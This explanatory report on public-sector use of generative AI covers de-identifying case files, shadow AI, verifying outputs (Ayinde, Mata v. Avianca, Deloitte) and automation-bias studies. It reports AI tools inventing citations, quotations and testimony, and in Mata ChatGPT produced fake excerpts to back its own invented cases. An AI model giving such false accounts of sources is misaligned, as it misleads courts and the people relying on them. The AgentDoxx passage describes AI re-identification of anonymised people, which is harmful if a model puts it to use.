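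This excludes every consumer tool. The caseworker may use Copilot for OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material, but must first remove the personal data unless the agency has built a summarising service and completed a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for it. At the Australian Department of Finance, the caseworker could instead ask the Privacy Team about using the file in Copilot's work mode.

The easiest way to remove personal data is to leave out whole documents. If the caseworker needs only a chronology and the grounds of appeal, the legal advice can stay out, and perhaps the neighbour's statement too. Staff then need to search the remaining pages for names, addresses, dates of birth, case numbers, signatures and photographs. Replacing each person's name with a consistent label, such as "Consultant A", keeps it clear who said what. Software can make a first pass, but Defra treats it as a best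 effort and requires someone on the team to check the result.

Even a careful check may leave the appellant identifiable. In children's cancer care, a named specialist facility, a rare diagnosis and a treatment date can together identify a patient even after all the standard identifiers have been removed, according to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026). The consultants' letters contain details of this kind. Defra's definition of personal data includes anything that could identify a person in combination with other data, so the edited file would still count as personal data.

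AI has made such identification much easier. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interview transcripts from public information about real people, removed all personal names, and asked AI models to identify the speakers. The five best configurations, all with web search, named the right person in 47 to 48% of the transcripts. Three models still identified 15 to 28% without web search. Wen and Li then masked named entities, such as places and organisations, in a sample of transcripts whose speakers the models had identified. At least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them.

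These figures probably overstate the risk for an ordinary appellant. The people behind the transcripts had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work, while most people who appeal against a benefits decision have left a smaller public trace. In 1,250 real anonymised interviews, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. But a colleague or neighbour who saw the appeal file could recognise the appellant without a web search. Wen and Li also found that adding plausible false details halved the models' average accuracy. A caseworker cannot use this defence because it would make the summary wrong.

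The caseworker should not use the tool to summarise the file if the summary needs the details that identify the appellant. It probably does here, because the appeal depends on a rare illness and the dates of treatment. The caseworker can still read the file personally and use the tool for general help, such as a template for a chronology. If the agency handles hundreds of these files, it has good reason to build and assess a proper summarising service.

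### Do bans push staff to unapproved tools?

Strict rules may fail if staff use AI where their employer cannot see it. Using AI tools that an employer has not approved is called shadow usage, or shadow AI. The Australian Government's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* states that "restrictive policies drive significant shadow usage", but offers no evidence for the claim.

Surveys show that staff commonly use AI in ways their employers don't allow. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people, in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policy and 61% had avoided revealing their use. HRreview's *Staff turn to unauthorised AI as demand outpaces workplace policies* reports a more recent survey for the software company PagerDuty, in which two-thirds of office professionals had used AI tools at work that they believed were not permitted.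 These numbers don't show that strict policies cause the rule-breaking. A stricter policy prohibits more uses, so more of what staff already do breaks the rules, and sometimes employers tighten their policies in response to misuse. Samsung, for example, banned generative AI tools in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot.

Danish data show more clearly what happens without official support. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 25,000 workers in eleven occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including office clerks, teachers and legal professionals. Where the employer neither encouraged chatbots nor provided a tool or training, about 41% of workers had used one at work at least once and 7% used one daily. Only about 6% of employers prohibited chatbots, so these figures mostly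 describe workplaces without a ban, but they do suggest that many employees start using AI before their employer supports it.

Bans still deter some people from using AI. *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) reports an earlier Danish survey, which found that employer restrictions often hindered workers who saw a benefit in the tool. Among 1,017 American desk workers who already used AI, 28.3% said they would continue under a ban and another 14.5% said they might, according to Accounting Today's *People say they'd use AI even if it was banned*. More than half gave neither answer. What people say they would do is weak evidence, but it fits the Danish finding that restrictions reduce use without ending it.

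Some of the AI use that continues under a ban moves to private devices. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) describes interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, three of whom had used AI on personal laptops despite a total ban at work. One interviewee could not keep switching windows to read a chat message while colleagues waited in a meeting. Complying with a ban can be harder for such employees than for their sighted colleagues, and an employer should consider this before imposing one.

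Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared Italian software developers with Austrian and French ones. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the likelihood of releasing software fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also turned to tools for getting around internet blocks. The study found no clear drop in the developers' overall activity, so the loss of output may have been smaller than the fall in releases suggests. A national block is easier to evade than an employer's, because an employer controls the work computer and can discipline staff.

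A ban therefore seems to reduce AI use overall but move some of the remaining use to personal accounts, where the organisation has no contract or log. None of these studies measured whether bans increased or reduced leaks of confidential information. A ban may still be the safer choice for an agency with very sensitive files and good control of its devices, as OVIC decided for child protection.

Other agencies can allow the tools and restrict the inputs. In 2025, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) dropped its ban on staff using ChatGPT and similar tools (Trendall, 2025, *DWP reverses ban on ChatGPT and other generative AI tools*). DWP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* lets staff use approved and online tools where their work requires it, but they need approval from a governance board before entering personal data, OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material or unpublished code. The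 Australian government offers staff its own tool, GovAI Chat, which processes data within the country, according to the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan*. This gives staff less reason to open a personal account, provided that the official tool is good enough for the work.

### Does withholding context make outputs worse?

Removing details protects people, but it may also remove what the model needs to give a good answer. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, tested how much detail could be removed. Their software could keep each personal detail in a prompt, make it vaguer ("a city in the U.S." for "New York") or delete it. It began with the most heavily edited version and restored details until the answer passed a quality check. For everyday requests, the software put the missing details back into the answer, then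 compared it with the answer to the full prompt.

Strong models needed few personal details to give acceptable answers. On everyday requests, GPT-5's answers were acceptable with 85.7% of the personal details deleted and another 8.6% made vaguer. For the smallest model, only 19.3% could be deleted. On multiple-choice questions in medicine and law, GPT-4.1 still answered correctly with 98% deleted. Many people therefore share personal details that don't improve the answer, and they have even less reason to do so when using better models.

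An office cannot easily copy the method, because the software had to try many versions of each prompt and check every answer. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to predict in one step what could be removed, the models usually kept more than necessary. An exam question also has a fixed answer that seldom depends on who the patient is or where they live, whereas the names and dates in a case file may determine the outcome.

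Software that removes identifiers from medical records sometimes deletes words that identify nobody, such as a clinical term it mistakes for a name. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) reports a review by physicians in which most of these errors changed the clinical meaning of the note.

In the disability appeal, the appellant may have missed the deadline because of an emergency hospital stay. If the caseworker removes the health information and the dates, the summary will show a late appeal without the reason. Every statement in it would be true, but the appellant would look careless. People with unusual circumstances are most at risk from such omissions, because the facts that make them identifiable are often the ones their case depends on.

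Data minimisation limits data to what the purpose requires, so the caseworker does not have to remove those facts. A fair summary must include the hospital stay. The caseworker can remove the neighbour's phone number, which the summary does not need. If the remaining facts are too sensitive for the available tool, the agency needs to use a tool that may lawfully receive them or have a person read the file.

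## How should an AI output be checked before it is used?

Suppose the agency handling the disability appeal builds a summarising service that may lawfully receive the whole file. The caseworker now gets a two-page summary and is told to check it. A summary can be wrong in several ways, and a check that finds one kind of error will often miss the others.

### What there is to check

| Check | Possible error in the appeal summary | How to find it |
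|---|---|---|
| The source exists | It cites a tribunal decision that no tribunal made | Look up the decision in an official database |
| The source supports the statement | It cites a real decision about a different rule | Read the cited passage |
| The facts of the case are right | It gives the wrong date for a hospital admission | Compare the date with the hospital's letter |
| Nothing important is missing | It leaves out the hospital stay | Read the main documents without relying on the summary |
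| The reasoning supports the conclusion | It mentions the hospital stay but concludes that the appellant had no excuse for the delay | Have someone who knows the rules work through the argument |

Software can do much of the checking for invented sources. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, has a free service that compares the citations in a legal brief with more than 18 million real ones. But Hicks (2026) warns in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that finding a case does not show that it supports the argument, so somebody has to read it. Checking whether a later court overturned the case requires a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions. For a weak argument, Hicks recommends a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

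Facts about a particular case are rarely in any public database. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes an appeal in which ChatGPT invented police testimony. Looking up every legal citation would not have exposed the invented testimony, because testimony has to be checked against the trial record.

A summary can also be accurate and still lead to an unsupported conclusion. In December 2026 a public tracker of AI failures listed a Nebraska case in which a lawyer had cited two fictitious decisions. The entry correctly reported that the lawyer denied using generative AI, but still named generative AI as the system involved. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) pointed out that the court had not determined where the citations came from.

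### The *Ayinde* ruling

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the English High Court dealt with lawyers in separate cases who had put false legal material before a court. Frederick Ayinde had sued a London council for not housing him while it reviewed his homelessness application. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. One had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. The barrister also wrote that the law "requires" councils to provide housing during a review, when the statute only allows them to.

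The council's solicitor wrote on 4 February 2025 that the cases could not be found. The law centre representing Ayinde asked the barrister for copies several times but never received them. On 5 March it sent a reply that the barrister had drafted, in which it dismissed the false citations as "cosmetic errors" and refused to explain them. The law centre's solicitor had asked only for "me" and "I" in the draft to be changed to "we". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

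The barrister denied using AI, but later accepted that they might have relied on AI-generated summaries in search results without realising what they were. The High Court considered that the barrister had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI and then lied about it in a witness statement, and that either would be contempt of court. The judges decided against contempt proceedings, partly because the barrister was so junior and questions about their supervision were unanswered, but referred the barrister to the profession's regulator. They also referred the law centre's solicitor, who had responded inadequately to a clear warning. The centre, an overstretched charity, did not routinely check barristers' citations.

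In the other case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. He had done legal research himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor put it before the court unchecked. A court assistant listed 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. Many of the other 27 did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the argument, so checking only that each case existed would have missed these errors. One invented decision was attributed to the judge dealing with the application.

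The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before advising a client or addressing a court. These sources include the government's legislation database, the National Archives, the official law reports and reputable legal publishers. The same duty applies when somebody else did the research. Professional bodies had been publishing warnings since 2023, and the judges concluded that guidance alone was not enough. They told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, and said that courts would ask about them in future cases.

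### How common are invented citations?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinations, meaning material that an AI model has made up. It held 2,334 cases worldwide on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers, as Hicks notes. Charlotin generally counts a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the database omits false citations that nobody noticed.

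The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He mainly credits better AI models, which is plausible, but the latest figures may still rise as he finds more decisions. In the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

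The most recent notable sanction came on 4 December 2026, when Nebraska's Supreme Court, in *State v. Smith*, removed the false citations and the arguments that depended on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. It held that lawyers must verify citations whether or not they use AI. In June, the federal appeals court for the western United States had imposed heavier penalties, fining lawyers $2,500 each and suspending them from practising before it for six months. The court said they might have been penalised less if they had admitted using AI and apologised when they corrected their filing, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company. Whether a lawyer must also compensate a client for such a mistake is a separate question of civil liability.

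### Why asking the tool again is weak evidence

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, the court could not find several decisions that a lawyer had cited and ordered the lawyer to produce them. The lawyer asked ChatGPT, which had supplied the cases, to summarise them. It produced excerpts from decisions that did not exist, and the judge called their legal analysis "gibberish".

Agreement between two answers from the same model adds little evidence that they are correct, because the model usually has the same gaps in its information both times. If both answers are in the same chat, the first also becomes part of the input for the second. A British tax tribunal had suggested telling AI tools not to answer if unsure, and asking them for the weaknesses in a case. In *Ayinde*, the High Court replied that neither step materially reduces the risk. It did not criticise the tribunal's suggestion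 to ask for specific paragraph numbers, which are useful because a person can open the paragraph and read it.

Tools that search real documents before answering are more reliable, but they still make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article reporting that leading legal research products of this kind hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33%. Newer products may do better. A second model can compare a summary with the file and list possible errors. Each error it finds can save the caseworker time, but an empty list does not prove the summary is right.

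### Omissions and plausible summaries

A checker can discover an invented citation by searching for it, but an omission leaves nothing in the output to search for. The caseworker could confirm every sentence of the appeal summary against the file and still miss the hospital stay that the summary left out.

Reviewers can check an output better if they read the source first. The caseworker can look through the application and the medical letters and list what a fair summary must include, then check the summary against that list, which might be only five lines long. Someone who starts with a summary that describes the appellant as disorganised may read the file as confirming that description.

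Better models have not removed this problem. Hicks describes recent tests of AI-written legal briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes needlessly conceded points, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The cases were real and the briefs could pass for ordinary legal writing. A lawyer would notice a dropped argument only if they knew the earlier filing contained it.

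### The Deloitte report

The errors in Deloitte's report for the Australian government came from work that many people would consider clerical. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises welfare recipients who miss obligations such as job-search requirements. DEWR agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code. In a letter of 2 September, Deloitte (2025) said its team had also used AI for two publishing tasks at the end of the review. The team had asked it to shorten their own summary of a court case, and to produce complete citations in the right style from their source list and draft citations.

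On 22 August 2025, after the report's publication, the *Australian Financial Review* asked Deloitte about four academic references that appeared to be wrong. Deloitte confirmed that AI tools had introduced errors into the citations, and a wider review found more. One of the four references was a book attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, a shorter statement that Deloitte prepared alongside the report, gave the same book as an example of the academic literature the firm had reviewed. The error therefore cast doubt on Deloitte's account of its method.

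According to Fortune (2025), the corrected report, dated 26 September, omitted an invented quotation from a federal judge and references to nonexistent reports. Deloitte maintained that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true, since the publishing tasks came after the analysis, but invented references make it harder for readers to check the findings. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". DEWR had to replace the report again on 3 February 2026.

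Deloitte had trained the whole team to review AI outputs against source materials. The firm wrote in its September letter that the team's review had corrected some errors but not all. In October its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to DEWR and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte (2025)). The firm refunded A$97,587 of the A$440,000 contract, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The Department of Finance admitted it had learned of the errors from the media.

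A team that uses AI to format or shorten a finished report has to check the report again afterwards. The request to "complete" citations was particularly risky because the tool could fill a gap with a plausible but false title. Comparing every finished citation with its source would probably have caught the false references.

### How much checking is enough?

The American Bar Association, the main US lawyers' organisation, says in its ethics guidance on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512 (2024), that the amount of verification "will necessarily depend" on the tool and the task (as quoted by Vaquill). The opinion does not set a number of checks, but it requires managers to have clear policies. The UK Government's *AI Playbook* (2025) requires a person to validate any high-risk decision that AI has influenced.

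An organisation can decide how thoroughly to check an AI output by asking how much harm an error could do and how easily someone could reverse it. If AI drafts the agenda for a training day, the organiser can read it once and send a correction if a room number is wrong. A public web page needs more checking because people may act on an error before anyone corrects it. In an example from Digital.govt.nz, an official uses AI to summarise a long public document for a government website. The official tells their manager and asks a colleague to review the summary. Before publishing, they check that the summary is accurate, culturally appropriate and not missing important context.

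Refusing a disability grant calls for all five checks and a second person, because the applicant can challenge the refusal but may have to live without the money for months. Where a mistake cannot be undone, as when a court separates a child from its parents, the responsible professional should make the assessment from the original documents and use AI only to help find material in them. A small error also deserves more attention when it is repeated across thousands of cases, because the organisation would have to find and reopen every one.

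People cannot review each reply from a public chatbot before a user sees it. For such tools, the UK Government wants full testing before launch, regular checks afterwards and a way for users to report problems and get a human review.

The quality of a check also depends on what the checker knows. According to April 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales, AI tools are a poor way to find new information that a judge cannot verify independently, but they may be useful as a reminder of material the judge would recognise as correct. A specialist in disability benefits can therefore check a summary faster than a new recruit can. If a proper check would take longer than writing the summary by hand, the office should not use AI for that task.

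How thoroughly an output should be checked depends on its use, which can change after the first check. A caseworker may skim a summary written for a team meeting, and a colleague may then paste it into a decision letter. The colleague needs to check it again for its new use.

### Disclosure and records

Public bodies differ on when to tell people about AI use. The Australian Department of Finance requires staff to disclose AI content that significantly influences decisions on policy, advice or operations, that people could mistake for human work, or that no subject expert has checked. According to IDM, staff need not disclose AI use in routine drafts and summaries that they have reviewed and approved. These rules can conflict, because a reader could mistake almost any well-written summary for human work. For the disability appeal, disclosure is safer because the summary may influence the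 outcome.

The UK Government tells public bodies to label automated replies. Central departments must also publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making. These records help the public see which systems a department has, but anyone who wants to challenge a decision also needs to know what the tool contributed to their case.

American courts have no common rule on disclosing AI use. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it. The federal appeals court for the western states required certification for two years, but only from a firm it had sanctioned. A 2026 amendment to one state's court rules, described by the UNC Law Library, requires filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. This seems more useful than just disclosing AI use,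 because it covers invented citations from any source.

Witness statements are different because their value depends on whose account they give. In a serious assault case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a "tear-jerking" victim statement that would achieve the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). Even if every fact had been right, the emphasis would have come from the officer's prompt. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, recommended that witnesses and experts declare any use of AI in preparing their evidence, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026).

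A disclosure should name the task as well as the tool. Deloitte's corrected report stated that the firm had used generative AI for "traceability and documentation gaps", according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). Few readers would guess from that wording that a tool had completed the footnotes.

The Australian Government forbids its staff to let generative AI make the final decision, and expects them to be able to explain and justify their advice and decisions. An official who kept no record may be unable to do so a year later. The barrister in *Ayinde* deleted their list of cases on a senior colleague's advice, so could not show the High Court where the false citations came from. An office should keep the prompt, the original output and a note of the changes with the case file, because a chat left in the tool may disappear.

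### A worked record

The following invented record concerns whether an agency should accept a late disability appeal. The agency requires a second officer to check because a refusal would end the case.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Asked | Summarise the file in two pages, give a page number for every statement and list any reasons for the delay. |
| Used | The agency's summarising service, with 226 of the 240 pages. The caseworker left out 14 pages of legal advice. |
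| Checked by the caseworker | Read the application and both consultants' letters before opening the summary. Compared all 23 dates with the cited pages. Looked up the one tribunal decision cited and read the relevant paragraph. |
| Checked by a senior officer | Read the consultants' letters and the draft decision, and applied the rule on late appeals. |
| Changed | Added the emergency hospital stay on page 143, which the summary had omitted. Corrected one date. Deleted the statement that the appellant had "ignored" reminders, because the file contained no reminders. |
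| Decided | The caseworker accepted the appeal because the appellant was in hospital when the deadline passed. |
| Disclosed | The decision letter explains that AI summarised the file, and that the caseworker read the medical evidence and made the decision. |
| Kept | The prompt, the service's version number, the original summary, the corrected summary and this record. |

Staff could fill in such a form without opening the file, so the agency should sometimes ask another officer to repeat the checks.

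## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

A second officer who opens the file can still accept a wrong summary. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving professionals AI advice with known errors and counting how many follow it. Most of these experiments involve doctors, because a diagnosis is easier to mark right or wrong than a decision on a disability grant. The percentages may therefore not apply to office work, although caseworkers probably make similar mistakes.

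### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

In a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six invented patients in 75 minutes. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their outputs critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients.

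*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians offered error-free ChatGPT advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered advice with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap in the cases with errors was about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the errors cannot have misled everyone.

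The trial compared bad AI advice with good AI advice and had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), which announces a talk on this research, nevertheless describes the 14 points as a loss compared with unassisted physicians. A simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, is better evidence that wrong advice can be worse than none. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were without AI.

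In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied AI advice that comes with sources. They built CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines and textbooks and shows the passages its answer is based on. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease on their own. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

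Physicians kept their answer in 31 (65%) of the 48 decisions where they were right at first and CORA was wrong. When they saw no support for CORA's answer in the cited passages, they kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions, compared with 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one passage supported it.

These numbers are small and do not prove that the citations caused the mistakes. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged the passages more generously. But the physicians were doing what a careful office would ask them to do. They read the source and decided whether it supported the statement, and the software had even highlighted the relevant sentences. Chanda and colleagues think a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof when it does not establish the answer. A caseworker could make the same mistake with a real tribunal decision that is about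 late appeals but applies a different rule.

Doctors in ordinary practice may be less easily swayed by AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. The researchers could do little better than chance at telling these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, which suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the assessments. The researchers did not plant any errors, so the trial does not show whether the doctors would have caught them.

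### Earlier research on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine against other evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation. A person can accept a wrong recommendation, or can overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. A caseworker who misses a hospital stay because an AI summary left it out makes the second kind of mistake.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment before the recent trials, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

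| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these mammograms wrong. The AI was simulated, so the experiment shows how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine, not how a real product performs.

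Later work with language models found that the way a tool presents its advice can change how often people follow its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. The researchers left the model's own errors in place.

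Radiologists who saw little explanation followed a wrong AI diagnosis in 25 to 31% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. With step-by-step reasoning, they did so in 30% of cases. With a ranked list of five diagnoses, they followed a wrong top diagnosis in 63 to 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so readers stop considering diagnoses that are not on it.

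The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were also the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above those without AI. Part of this advantage may come from the model, which was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a brief answer. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this difference in model accuracy. It was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, but that comparison left out many of the cases where the formats could have made a difference.

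Explanations do not always help reviewers catch errors. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions that summarises earlier trials, cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations of the advice did not correct this. An office should therefore not assume that reviewers will catch more errors just because a tool provides explanations.

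### When does review reduce errors?

Reviewers also change outputs that were right. Suppose an AI tool produces 1,000 decisions and 5% are wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions. The reviewer corrects 20 of the 50 errors but introduces 19 new ones by overturning correct decisions, which leaves 49 errors, one fewer than before the review.

If the tool improves and the reviewer does not, review makes things worse:

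| AI error rate | Errors without review | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 16 | 136 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | about 20 | about 26 |

The general condition needs three rates. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, which is the same as

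*e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*).

For this reviewer, the threshold is 0.02 / 0.42, or about 4.8%. If the AI's error rate is below that, the organisation would have fewer errors if it used the AI's outputs unreviewed.

The calculation assumes that every case has one right result and that a reviewer who rejects a wrong output replaces it with the right one. It also assumes that *c* and *f* stay the same when the tool improves, but they may change. A reviewer who sees one error in a hundred outputs may stop looking for errors, or come to trust the tool and overturn fewer correct outputs. The experiments cannot show whether this happens, because in several of them the AI was wrong in 20 to 50% of cases.

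The formula also counts every error as equally harmful. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer corrects four errors and introduces about 20, so review is still worthwhile if each corrected error would have been more than about five times as harmful as each new one. For example, an agency might think it far worse to wrongly stop a disabled person's income than to pay someone a grant for a few extra weeks. It could then let one reviewer overturn a refusal but require two to overturn an approval.

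In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists given step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70% of the model's wrong diagnoses. They also rejected about 9% of its correct diagnoses when the explanation was correct, and 6% when it was not. In 1,000 such cases, the model would make 200 errors, and the radiologists would reject about 139 of them. At the 9% rate, they would also reject about 74 of its 800 correct diagnoses. To improve on the model, they would therefore have to find the right diagnosis in more than half of the cases where they rejected a wrong one.

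### When the AI is better than the reviewer

Such overrides become riskier as AI gets better than the people who check it. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) announced a study in *Science* of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system worked through simulated cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests as a doctor would. On 304 very hard cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time. Generalist physicians did so 36% of the time with textbooks and the internet, and 22% without them. On cases drawn from emergency admissions, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

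The physicians worked separately from the AI, so the study did not measure how well they would review it. But a physician from this group who replaced every AI diagnosis with their own would reduce accuracy on the hard cases from 83% to 36%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to physicians, because hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams. TechCrunch made this criticism, as Park (2026) reported on the Korean news site iNews24. Microsoft's researchers will next test how well the system triages patients in emergency waiting rooms at a Boston hospital, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

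The AI was still wrong in 17% of the hard cases, so even a weaker diagnostician could help. By the formula above, a physician who corrected 40% of its errors could wrongly overturn up to about 8% of its correct diagnoses before doing more harm than good. To stay within that limit, the physician would need to override the AI only for a specific reason, such as a symptom the patient mentioned to a nurse but nobody recorded. A general feeling that the diagnosis is unlikely would be a poor reason, especially in cases chosen for their unusual diagnoses.

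*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were most likely to succeed where people outperformed the AI on their own, and in tasks that involved creating content. Reviewers who are better than the tool mostly override it for good reason, while those who are worse more often overturn correct outputs.

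Later medical trials have mostly found that AI helps doctors, but that doctors using AI do no better than the AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did well. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, AI did improve physicians' diagnoses, but the physicians with AI again showed no clear advantage over the AI alone. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did not exceed CORA's own accuracy either.

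An analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases found that groups of people and AI models together were more accurate than either alone, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. People and models tended to make different errors, which partly cancelled out, and the best results came from combining several people with several models. Combining judgments this way differs from having one employee approve one tool's output, and it works only if the human judgments stay independent of the AI's.

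### Does human oversight legitimise flawed tools?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. These policies assume that a person can recognise a bad recommendation and correct it. Green concluded from the research on automation bias and overrides that people generally cannot do this reliably, and argued that the policies can do more harm than good.

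If Green is right, a human reviewer makes a flawed tool look safe without making it safer. An agency can answer objections by promising that an official will always decide, without showing that the tool is good enough to use. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official. Green therefore wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all before they adopt it, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. Green then wants the public to be able to review and approve the plan.

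Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) defend oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, though they accept much of this criticism. They agree that oversight may sometimes be humanly impossible, and that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. But they think an organisation can design it properly. To do so, the organisation has to assign people to the task, train them, and make sure they can recognise a problem and have the power to act on it. They would judge oversight by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe.

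They also want oversight at more than one level. One person may correct individual outputs, while others look for patterns across many cases and a compliance officer checks that the organisation meets its legal duties. The Victorian child protection case shows why this could help. When the department reviewed a year of the unit's work, it found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 cases, which nobody could have known from reading a single court report.

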